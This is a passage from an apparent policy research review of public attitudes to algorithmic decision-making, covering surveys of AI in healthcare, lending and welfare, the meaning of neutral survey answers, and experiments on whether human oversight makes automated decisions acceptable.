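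In another meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). They argue that resistance depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. If so, part of the apparent difference between medicine and hiring, for example, could come from differences in research methods between the two fields. The UK government experiment avoids this problem because the same people judged all six uses in the same format. The differences between uses were still large.

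### What people expect the software to get right

The explanations can be checked against the benefits and concerns that people ticked in the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. The answers seem at first to support the explanation based on the need for individual treatment. The most common concern about loan software, at 59%, was that it would be less able than bank staff to take account of individual circumstances. For welfare software the figure was 60%. This concern was not among the top three for cancer scans.

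The list of concerns for cancer scans did not include worry about individual circumstances. Almost identical shares of people chose that concern for loans and for welfare, yet loan software had a positive average net benefit score and welfare software a negative one. The concern may lower both scores, but it can't explain the gap between them.

Accuracy is a better check, because for seven of the eight uses people could tick in one list that the AI would be better than humans at the task and in the other that it would be worse. The wording varied slightly, as the question about robotic care assistants asked about effectiveness rather than accuracy.

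| Use of AI | Better than humans | Worse than humans | Average net benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 66% | 13% | Positive |
| Cancer risk from a scan | 46% | 23% | Positive |
| Loan repayment risk | 30% | 25% | Positive |
| Robotic care assistants | 37% | 42% | Negative |
| Driverless cars | 32% | 43% | Negative |
| Welfare eligibility | 23% | 35% | Negative |
| Mental health chatbots | 7% | 49% | Negative |

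Scores were positive for the three uses where more people expected AI to do better than expected it to do worse, and negative for the other four. This is good evidence that people judge a use by how capable they think the software is. It doesn't prove that beliefs about accuracy come first, because someone who already dislikes driverless cars may tick every drawback on the list. Beliefs about accuracy also don't explain the exact order of the scores, since cancer scans scored higher than facial recognition even though people were more confident in facial recognition.

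Other reasons match the ranking less well. The fear that professionals would rely too heavily on the software was most common for cancer scans (64%), the use with the highest score.

Expected discrimination doesn't explain the ranking either. For loans, 44% thought software would be less likely than bank staff to discriminate, and only 16% thought more likely. The balance was similar for welfare, at 39% and 14%. It was less favourable for cancer scans, where 32% expected less discrimination in healthcare and 21% expected more. If expected bias drove the ranking, people should have liked loan software better than cancer software.

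The difficulty of understanding decisions fits somewhat better, since 54% mentioned it for both loans and welfare, compared with 41% for cancer scans. It may be part of why people are warier of software that judges applications, but it can't explain why loans and welfare ended up on opposite sides of zero.

### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argue in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019) that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to depend on opinion or intuition. People saw data analysis and giving directions as objective, and hiring employees and recommending romantic partners as subjective. The research consisted of six experiments with more than 56,000 participants.

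In one experiment with real advertisements, people clicked on an advert for financial advice 1.8% of the time when the adviser was human and 1.6% of the time when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. On the researchers' measure, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. This is good evidence that the description of a task affects trust.

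The difference disappeared among participants who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Few people in 2019 had seen software do this. Now that more than a billion people use AI, much of the public knows that it can write a poem or a sympathetic message, so the distinction between objective and subjective tasks may matter less than it did.

Objectivity is a rather poor explanation of which decisions people accept. It fits the hostility to AI that makes hiring decisions, but it also predicts that people will prefer AI for assessing loan risk to AI for screening CVs. Respondents to the UK government experiment preferred the reverse. Castelo and colleagues also mostly studied people choosing an adviser, not people being judged by an algorithm.

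Qin and colleagues tested a similar idea across the studies in their meta-analysis. Thirteen coders rated how much each task involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion. If people trusted AI with analytical work, they should have preferred it for tasks high in logic and low in emotion, but they leaned slightly towards humans (*d* = −0.17), a result that could be due to chance. Where AI seemed less capable, people preferred humans about equally for emotional tasks (−0.50) and unemotional ones (−0.53). Logic and emotion are not quite the same as objectivity, but these results suggest that the kind of task matters mainly because it affects how well people expect AI to perform.

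### How much depends on the decision

Castelo and colleagues also found that people are less willing to rely on algorithms when more is at stake. Martin and Waldman (2022) studied this for decisions by companies in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, using vignettes that varied the data, the outcome, the rules around the system and the importance of the decision. People found algorithmic decisions less legitimate when the decisions were more important.

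The stakes of a decision help to explain differences in acceptance within a field. Far more Americans are comfortable with AI recommending films than deciding on mortgages, and many more would let AI schedule a medical appointment than diagnose them without a doctor. Stakes don't explain the differences between fields. If they did, people would accept AI less readily for detecting cancer than for marking essays, because a missed cancer can kill.

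High stakes also mean that people have more to gain if the software is good. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 85% of respondents selected earlier detection as a benefit of cancer software. Because cancer is so serious, a patient who believes this has a strong reason to want the software, and someone who doubts that it works has an equally strong reason to refuse it. High stakes may therefore strengthen whatever opinion people already have of a system's ability, though none of these studies tested that directly.

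When the stakes are high, people may ask for rules instead of rejecting AI. When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked in which areas governments should manage AI carefully, 29% chose healthcare, more than any other area. Healthcare was also the area people most often expected AI to improve (34%).

### Which data seem fair to use

People may accept a doctor's software that checks scans for cancer because the scans are obviously relevant, and distrust a lender's software because they suspect it uses their shopping habits. *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021), a master's thesis, examines how people decide which information is fair to use. It surveyed 2,157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each considered one of six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance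 rates, loans and unemployment aid.

Respondents judged whether it was fair to use various pieces of information. They also rated each piece on eight properties, such as whether it was reliable, private, relevant or under the person's control. Albach then trained a statistical model on the answers about one kind of decision, such as loans, and used it to predict fairness judgements about another, such as bail. The predictions were right about 80% of the time.

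People seem to apply much the same standard of fairness to very different decisions. In surveys, Albach asked people whether a piece of information increases the accuracy of a decision. With some exceptions, the answer to that one question predicted their fairness judgements better than any combination of seven other properties. If people react differently to the data used by a lender and a hospital, it is probably because they have different beliefs about whether the data make each decision more accurate.

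Greater accuracy doesn't always make people accept how a decision is made. In the Behavioural Insights Team's lending experiment, participants still penalised the use of social media data when they assumed that the bank's predictions were more accurate.

Albach's respondents also judged only the information, not whether an algorithm should decide at all. Somebody could think it fair to consider an applicant's income and still want a loan officer to make the decision. The thesis is good evidence about how people judge data, but it can't show how much of the gap in acceptance between cancer scans and loans comes from the data.

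### Finding people to help and turning people down

Expected ability holds up better in these tests than the other explanations, and the need for individual treatment gives people a second reason to prefer a human. But neither easily explains one result of the UK government experiment. AI that identifies people who need help with their energy bills scored 61.4, while AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits scored 44.5. Both uses involve working out who needs financial support, individual circumstances matter in both, and there is no obvious reason to think software is much better at one than the other.

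An important difference is that the energy software is used to find people to help, while the welfare software can turn down applicants. This could help explain why people prefer cancer scans to insurance claims systems, and fraud alerts to automated mortgage decisions. People may consider whether the software is used for their benefit as well as how good it is.

Another possible explanation for the energy result is that some respondents supported the cause without thinking much about the software. When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked where data offered the greatest opportunity to benefit the public, the most common answers were health (21%) and the cost of living (18%). The two most popular uses in the experiment, cancer detection and help with energy bills, belong to these areas.

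A vignette experiment could separate the two explanations. All participants would read about the same program, used by the same welfare agency with the same data and error rate. Half would read that it looks for people who are missing out on a benefit, and half that it looks for people who should no longer receive one. If the two groups rated the program differently, the cause it serves, its data and its accuracy could not explain the difference.

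## Why are so many people neutral or undecided?

Ranking algorithmic decisions by average score hides a large group of people who take neither side. In August 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked UK adults what effect AI would have on how fairly people are treated. The largest group, 38%, expected a neutral effect, while 31% expected a negative one and 22% a positive one. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI that reviews job applications, 30% said they were not sure.

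Some neutral or undecided people are probably still open to persuasion, and governments and companies that want to use machine learning may see the whole group that way. But others have a considered view that doesn't fit on the survey's scale. The size of the group also depends heavily on which answers researchers count as neutral.

### What a middle answer can mean

Suppose that researchers ask people to rate software that assesses welfare claims from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), and four people answer 5. They may have quite different reasons:

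| Reason for answering 5 | What the person thinks | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | I have never thought about this | Almost any information, or a differently worded question |
| Indifference | It would make little difference either way | Evidence that it matters |
| Ambivalence | It would pay people faster but turn down some who need the money | Evidence that one side outweighs the other |
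| Conditional acceptance | I would support it if a caseworker checked every refusal, and oppose it otherwise | Details of the procedure |

Researchers need further questions to find out why people give neutral answers. A "don't know" option identifies some of those without an opinion, though others may choose the middle because they don't like to admit they have none. Separate ratings of benefits and harms distinguish ambivalence from indifference, and an open question about what would change someone's mind can show what their acceptance depends on.

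The 2024 wave of the UK government's tracker survey asked about AI's overall effect and offered a "don't know" option. When asked about the effect on society, around 20% of respondents chose 5, the exact middle of the scale, and 4% said they didn't know. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 23% and 8%. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, concludes that many people are "still undecided or ambivalent about AI". Being undecided is very different from being ambivalent, and we can't tell which applies to a person who answers 5.

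Most people will take a side if pressed to choose. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 45% of Australians in 2024 said the potential benefits of AI outweighed its risks, 52% said the risks outweighed the benefits, and only 3% said "don't know" or "neither". The 97% who took a side may include people with only a slight leaning, who were counted the same as people who were certain.

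### How 58% became 20%

In the 2023 wave of the UK tracker, 58% of people were neutral about AI's effect on society, as UKAuthority reported in *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. A year later the neutral share was 20%, and *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) described opinion as split. More than a third of the population appears to have made up its mind within a year.

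Most of the drop in the neutral share comes from a new definition. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10 in both years. In 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation counted every answer from 4 to 7 as neutral. In 2024, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* counted only 5. The ONS asked 2,045 people the same kind of question in May 2023 and reported the neutral share under both definitions, so its figures show how much the definition alone changes the result.

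| Survey | Answers counted as neutral | Neutral | Positive and negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, August 2023 | 4 to 7 | 58% | More negative (25%) than positive (14%) |
| Tracker, July–August 2024 | 5 | 20% | More positive (43%) than negative (33%) |
| ONS, May 2023 | 4 to 7 | 62% | More negative (21%) than positive (18%) |
| ONS, May 2023 | 5 | 32% | Slightly more positive than negative |

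In the ONS data, the wider definition nearly doubles the neutral share and shifts the overall balance from slightly optimistic to pessimistic. The balance shifts because the range from 4 to 7 extends one point below the midpoint but two points above it. An answer of 3 counted as negative, while an answer of 7, equally far from the midpoint, counted as neutral. The 2023 tracker's finding that pessimists outnumbered optimists may therefore be partly or wholly due to the cut-off.

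The ONS figures also allow a rough comparison of the two tracker waves on the 2024 definition. In the ONS survey, 32 of every 62 people who answered from 4 to 7 chose exactly 5. If the same was true of the tracker in 2023, about 30% of its respondents chose 5 that year, compared with 20% in 2024. On this estimate, 28 points of the apparent fall come from the new definition, and about 10 points are a real fall.

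The estimate could easily be off by several percentage points. The tracker uses an online panel of UK adults, while the ONS surveyed people aged 16 and over in Great Britain only. In 2023, the tracker also limited the question to respondents who had heard of AI, but in 2024 it included all respondents.

### Two people with a net score of zero

The net benefit scores for eight uses of AI in the UK don't distinguish people with two strong views from people with none. Psychologists have a standard way to tell them apart. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) proposed measuring ambivalence from separate ratings of the positive side, *P*, and the negative side, *N*:

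ambivalence = (*P* + *N*) / 2 − |*P* − *N*|

The first term is the average strength of the two views, and the second is the gap between them. On this measure, someone is ambivalent if both views are strong and about equally so.

On the UK survey's four-step scales, "not at all" counts as 1 and "very" as 4. Someone who rates welfare software as very beneficial and very concerning has a net score of 4 − 4 = 0 and an ambivalence of (4 + 4)/2 − 0 = 4, the highest possible. Someone who rates it as not at all beneficial and not at all concerning also has a net score of 0, but an ambivalence of (1 + 1)/2 − 0 = 1.

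The formula gives more weight to the weaker view. If *S* is the smaller rating and *L* the larger, it simplifies to (3*S* − *L*)/2, so an extra point on the weaker side adds 1.5 and an extra point on the stronger side subtracts 0.5. This makes sense because an enthusiast becomes more torn by acquiring a worry and less torn by growing more enthusiastic. A pure enthusiast (4 and 1) scores −0.5, lower than the person with no strong view, so a low score means that someone isn't torn, not that they don't care. The formula also can't distinguish indifference from having no opinion, because both produce two low ratings.

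The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked every respondent about both benefit and concern, so researchers could use their data to calculate how many people are ambivalent. The published totals give only a range. For welfare software, 47% saw a benefit and 59% were concerned, so between 6% and 47% must have held both views. At the lower limit, nearly everyone holds just one of the two views. At the upper limit, almost half the public is torn and another 41% holds neither view. An agency trying to win support would face quite different tasks in the two cases.

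People who expect AI to benefit society can also be ambivalent about it. In its 2023 tracker, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. Among those who expected a positive effect on society, 53 wrote "scary", compared with 42 who wrote "interest" and 31 who wrote "excited".

### Reasons and conditions

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 people through the survey platform Prolific to find out how people weigh the two sides. About half judged five AI systems that would do a human job: a lawyer, a primary school teacher, an IT support specialist, a telemarketer, and an interviewer who determines eligibility for government programmes. The rest judged five health tools for personal use, from medical advice to recipe suggestions. Participants said whether each system should be developed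 and how confident they were, gave their reasons, and completed a sentence about what would reverse their decision.

Mun and colleagues gave respondents no middle option, counting a yes as 1 and a no as −1. The AI lawyer averaged 0.04, which means about 52% said yes and 48% said no. For the eligibility interviewer, the averages in the paper imply that about 59% wanted it developed. Respondents' confidence in their judgements about the five jobs averaged roughly 4 out of 5, so an average near zero can come from confident people who disagree, even if none of them is neutral.

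People who weigh costs against benefits can presumably end up neutral when the two seem about equal. Most people gave cost-benefit reasons, such as wider access to medical advice. These appeared in over 90% of the explanations about IT support and the nutrition tool, the two uses people disagreed about least. Others appealed to a rule, for example that dealing with a human is simply better. Someone with a rule against replacing teachers would oppose an AI teacher whatever its benefits. Such reasons were most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%), the two uses with the least support.

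Nearly everyone could name something that would change their mind. Mun and colleagues sorted the conditions into overlapping groups:

- 53.3% concerned how well the system works, such as how often it gets a diagnosis wrong;
- 42.3% concerned effects on society, such as lawyers losing their jobs;
- 31.8% concerned how people would use the system.

The paper gives the share of answers with no condition as 0.02%. That can't be right, because there were fewer than 1,000 answers, so a single one would be more than 0.1%. The figure is presumably a proportion, which would make the share 2%. Even that probably understates how many people have fixed views, since respondents had to complete a sentence that assumed a condition existed.

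The percentages are also approximate. A language model classified the answers, and its labels for performance and social effects agreed only moderately with those of human coders on a test set of 100. A sample of 197 volunteers can't show how common each condition is among the public.

Still, the study shows how much a short description leaves out. One condition given for developing the eligibility interviewer was that "it was only used to read and screen applications", with no power to decide. In an ordinary poll, someone with this view might answer "no" or "not sure", or choose the middle of the scale, depending on what they imagine the software does. The tracker's question about AI's effect on society gives even less detail, so many people who chose a middle answer may have meant "it depends".

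Other research suggests that conditional acceptance is common. *AI Public Dialogues*, run by the University of Cambridge initiative ai@cam, brought together 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024 to discuss AI in policing, education, health and energy. Participants saw benefits in all four areas but wanted guardrails (ai@cam, 2024). In the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. However, people who became more comfortable with a system might still not accept it, and some of the 72% may want laws that forbid it.

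### Does knowing more help people decide?

In a UK survey of 30,698 people by DSIT (2026), 97% had heard of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. But in late 2024 only 18% of the public had heard of AI for assessing welfare claims, so most respondents must have formed their opinion of it on the spot, from a sentence or two.

People seem willing to judge these systems without knowing much about them. Far more people were concerned about welfare software than had heard of it. Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019), in *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms*, found the same willingness across the European Union. In their survey, 48% of people did not know what an algorithm is. But 46% saw more benefits than problems in decisions by algorithms, 20% saw more problems, and only 34% took neither side, so at least 14% must have taken a side without knowing what an algorithm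 was. The British were relatively positive about algorithms, although 28% of them couldn't pick out a single field that uses them from a list in which every answer was correct.

Lack of knowledge probably makes opinions weaker and easier to change, but it doesn't reliably make them neutral. More knowledge doesn't push everyone in the same direction either. Grzymek and Puntschuh found that people who knew "a lot" about algorithms were more positive. In the UK's 2024 tracker, the odds of expecting AI to benefit society were 42% lower among people who couldn't explain what AI is, after the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit controlled for age, gender, education and several other characteristics. Because the unit combined neutral and negative answers, this analysis can't show whether people who know less are more often neutral or more often opposed.

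The kind of knowledge people have about AI also seems to matter. In Mun and colleagues' study, people who often used generative AI viewed the systems more favourably, while those who knew more about AI ethics viewed them less favourably. A campaign explaining how AI works could therefore have the opposite effect to one explaining how it goes wrong.

The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) concludes that Americans' engagement with AI shapes their views more than demographics do. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it and learn about it, so a correlation can't show that learning changed their minds. Trends over time don't suggest that knowing more about AI reassures people either. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of UK adults who said they could at least partly explain AI rose from 57% to 71%, while the share who chose "scary" as their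 one word for AI rose from about 9% to 14% of valid answers.

### What happened in the social care workshops

A better test is to measure people's opinions before and after giving them information. Two news reports make it sound as if Nesta did this in its workshops on Magic Notes, software that writes up social workers' meetings. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports that only 13% of participants were satisfied with current social care, "but after discussion and review" 74% believed the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. TechRound places the 13% figure "before discussion" and the 74% figure after it, and adds that support rose as people came to understand the system.

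The 13% were satisfied with how social care works today, while the 74% approved of the software, Magic Notes. Social Enterprise UK treats the figures separately and takes the first as a sign of deep dissatisfaction with the care system. Someone could have arrived at the workshop unhappy with social care and already in favour of Magic Notes. Their dissatisfaction might even be a reason to welcome a tool that promises to free up social workers' time. Without an earlier answer to the question about benefits and risks, we can't tell from the 74% how many people changed their minds.

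Nesta's national poll can't supply the missing baseline because it surveyed different people and covered AI in social care generally. Nesta's press release is worded more carefully than the news reports and says only that many participants thought, after the consultation, that the tool could help improve services.

The procedure was more thorough than an ordinary poll. Nesta prepares videos about a tool and has them checked for accuracy and balance. Participants watch them in groups, weigh the benefits against the risks, and record their answers on tablets or through a video call. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes the exercise as a way to involve the public in assessing AI tools. According to Social Enterprise UK, participants worried about accuracy, privacy and overreliance, and strongly expected social workers to check and approve every summary.

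Some of the 74% therefore probably accepted the tool conditionally. The same may be true of the 83% who felt positive about social workers using it, a figure from Beam, which makes the software. The workshops are decent evidence that people can judge a tool favourably once they know what it does and who checks it, but they give little evidence that discussion changed the views of people who had been undecided.

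### What happens when people read success stories

A poll in September 2026 did compare trust before and after people received information. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reports that Morning Consult presented 65 real examples of AI in use to 1,522 US adults. Trust in AI rose from 41% to 55%. The examples that most often increased trust were:

- a tool that flagged more than 130,000 at-risk veterans and helped to connect them with care (56%);
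- a system that flagged suspicious transactions before any money left the account (56%);
- software that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis (55%);
- a tool for early warnings of extreme weather (55%);
- a hospital system that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20% (54%).

Each of these percentages is the share of people who said the example made them trust AI somewhat or a lot more, although Scribner calls it a "bump". Overall trust rose 14 points, well outside the three-point margin of error. This rise is consistent with the favourable reaction of Americans who read about a specific cervical cancer test.

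The rise in trust probably overstates the effect balanced information would have, because all 65 examples were positive. After reading them, people could also easily guess which answer the pollsters wanted. Morning Consult measured trust during the same survey, so the effect may have faded within days. A list of wrongful arrests and mistaken benefit cuts might have lowered trust just as quickly.

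The two totals don't show whether AI won over sceptics, as the headline claims. The 14-point rise in trust could have come from people who distrusted AI or from people with no firm opinion, who would presumably be easier to persuade. The five most persuasive examples all describe AI that protects people or finds those who need help. None involves refusing anyone a loan, a job or a benefit, so the rise in trust is weak evidence that people who are undecided about such decisions would come to accept them.

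## Does putting a human in the decision make it acceptable?

Some people who are undecided about software that judges welfare claims would probably accept it if a caseworker checked every refusal. European law rests on a similar idea. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

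Experiments suggest that involving a human makes algorithmic decisions only modestly more acceptable. About half of Americans want no AI in several important decisions, even as an assistant. Human oversight may reassure people more than it should, because reviewers often fail to correct the software's mistakes.

### Opposition to AI as an assistant

Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 US adults about AI in five decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole, or priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final choice without human supervision. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should not be used at all.

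Letting AI assist while a human makes the final decision was supported by 34% of respondents for hiring and 26% for parole. Including those who would let AI decide alone, less than 44% accepted any role for it in hiring, and less than 36% in parole. At least 45% opposed any use of AI in each, so opponents outnumbered those who accepted some use, perhaps narrowly for hiring and clearly for parole. At least a tenth of respondents must have taken none of the three positions on parole, presumably because they were unsure.

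Lack of contact with AI can't explain much of this opposition, since 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Respondents were recruited online to fill quotas rather than drawn at random, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But support for full automation was also low a year earlier, when Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* found that only 7% to 9% of New Jersey residents would let AI make the final decision in the same five areas.

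The result also depends on which decisions researchers study. Yam and colleagues found that people were much more open to AI with human review for tasks such as translating for patients, where the software does not decide what anybody gets.

### A legal right to a human

In a Johns Hopkins University survey published in June 2026, 79% of Americans wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medical care, 76% in legal proceedings and 74% in education. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the 2,122 respondents also wanted this right in benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included the people with the most positive views of AI.

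People can want this right without opposing algorithmic decisions. Someone might be happy for software to process a routine claim but want a person available if something goes wrong. Dealing with a person is also different from having a person decide. Staff at a benefits office could be limited to reading out the software's decision, and it is unclear whether respondents would think this met their demand.

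The right might have drawbacks that people don't think of when they answer a survey. *Spectrum AI* argues that an absolute right to opt out of AI review could harm other claimants. If "AI review" included software that checks forms for blank fields, and many people opted out, an agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer for a decision. This argument applies to an unlimited right, and is much weaker against a right to human review in the few cases where a claimant faces a serious loss.

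### Four degrees of human involvement

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied what the human does in a decision to find out how much the human adds. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three public decisions: whether police should search everybody in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where the authorities should place a refugee.

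All three descriptions that a participant read had the same degree of human involvement, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **Human alone:** an official analyses the case and decides without software.
- **Close review:** the software gives its assessment, but the official always analyses the case as well before deciding.
- **Occasional review:** the official usually relies on the software alone and analyses only some cases, but is free to overrule it.
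- **Full automation:** the software decides and no official can overrule it.

Participants then rated how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected its predictions to be, both from 1 to 7. They never learned the outcome of a case, so it could not affect their answers. In the school scenario, a board replaced the single official.

| Procedure | Fairness, all scenarios | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Expected accuracy |
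|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Close review | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Occasional review | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Full automation | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Participants rated close review as the fairest procedure overall and full automation as the least fair, but the differences were small. The gap between these two was 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation, using the value of 1.55 that the researchers assumed in one of their calculations. Their measure of effect size, *r*, where 0 means no difference, was 0.155 for close review compared with full automation, 0.086 for close review compared with a human alone, and 0.068 for a human alone compared with full automation. Even full automation scored above 4, the middle of the scale.

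The small difference between a human alone and occasional review could be due to chance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people don't seem to care much whether a human does all the work or the computer does most of it. That fits their averages, but for school admissions, participants rated a human board clearly fairer than occasional review.

In the policing scenario, a human alone scored no better than full automation. The researchers suggest that people may have lost trust in police officers after repeated abuses of authority, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. If so, involving a human reassures people only when they trust that kind of human. For the same reason, an insurer might gain little by promising that its own staff will review every refused claim.

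The ratings seem hard to reconcile with the Rutgers survey, in which about half of Americans did not want AI used even as an assistant. One reason is that each participant in the experiment judged only one degree of human involvement, so nobody had to choose between a procedure with software and one without it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its participants were people who took paid online tasks, 63% of them men and only 2% over 65. It is better evidence of how much a human reviewer changes people's opinions than of how many people accept the result.

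### How much depends on expected accuracy?

People may prefer human involvement simply because they think it prevents mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested this with a regression that adjusted for how accurate people expected the decisions to be. With controls for the scenario and participants' characteristics, close review scored 0.25 points higher than a human alone before this adjustment and 0.11 points higher after it. People seem to like close review largely because they expect an official and software together to be more accurate than either alone.

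Expected accuracy explained much less of the dislike of full automation. Participants rated full automation 0.25 points less fair than a human alone, and accounting for expected accuracy only reduced the gap to 0.21. They expected about the same accuracy from both, so they must have had another reason for thinking full automation less fair.

The experiment doesn't identify that reason. One possibility, suggested by research on procedural justice, is that people want authorities to treat them with dignity and may feel that a computer treats them as a data point. But participants answered nearly the same way whether they imagined the procedure being used on themselves or on the public, so the reason is unlikely to be only fear about their own case.

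The accuracy results are somewhat uncertain because participants rated fairness and accuracy one after the other. Someone who liked a procedure may have given it high marks on both. That would make expected accuracy seem to explain more of close review's advantage than it does.

If people object to full automation for reasons other than accuracy, more accurate software won't remove the objection, though the gain in accuracy may outweigh it. In the conjoint experiment with American job seekers, accuracy mattered about as much as human involvement.

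### The effect of an assurance

Institutions usually tell people about human involvement in a sentence or two. Naomi Aoki (2021) tested this kind of message in an online experiment and concluded that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" benefits public trust in AI. In the UK government's conjoint experiment, respondents preferred a human who is always responsible to the other safeguards. But such an assurance can be true even if the human approves everything the software recommends.

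People who use an algorithm themselves also like to keep some control. In a Swiss experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants could get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

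Among participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. Being able to adjust the estimate raised that share to 73%. It also made participants more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

Participants made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them less when they did. Yet the vast majority believed that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

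Participants in this experiment used the algorithm to earn a bonus, and it made no decisions about them. They also had little chance of doing better than the model, because they saw only a short profile of each pupil, with no information the model lacked, and never found out how accurate their earlier predictions had been. A loan officer who can phone an applicant for more information has a much better chance of improving on a model's prediction.

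### Can a human make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes the main objection to relying on human oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the algorithms' errors and biases remain. But the policies still reduce scrutiny, because they seem to address critics' worries that government algorithms are inaccurate, biased or too inflexible for important decisions. This allows an agency to adopt a flawed system and avoid accountability for the harm it causes.

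The objection holds even if reviewers prevent some harm, as long as they prevent less than the public and the regulators suppose. In that case, greater acceptance is part of the problem, because people who would have opposed the system stop opposing it.

An AI system's errors can mislead even diligent reviewers. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants in two experiments judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support swayed their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the wider problem that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

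Human oversight can fail badly in practice, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used software to identify possible fraud, and human oversight was part of the process. According to HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, the result was discriminatory, and the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant amounts. This is a single case, so it does not show how often oversight fails.

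### When human review works

The best recent evidence for the other side comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of social workers in one county who decide each weekday morning which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each family and can investigate about 30% of the reports.

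For a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 reports, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The score was based on past child welfare records. Workers did not have to use it and were free to decide as they liked. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the highest-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the tool led them to look at facts it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The difference in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children roughly halved, but that result was not statistically significant.

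The trial is strong evidence against the view that humans with software must do worse than software alone, but weaker evidence against Green's argument. It compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it shows that software can improve human decisions, not that humans catch the software's errors. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They based this estimate on simulations because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

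The social workers had advantages that the Swiss students lacked. They knew what the caller had just reported, while the score used only past records, and they discussed each case in a group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another paper with a similar conclusion, that people recognised and overruled wrong recommendations when they were free to consider additional information. This was easier for people with experience of making such decisions without software. The paper contrasts people who can overrule the software with a "token human", whose presence changes nothing.

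*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tired reviewers may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. A recruiter who can overrule a score but never sees the application has the power to intervene but not enough knowledge to recognise a problem.

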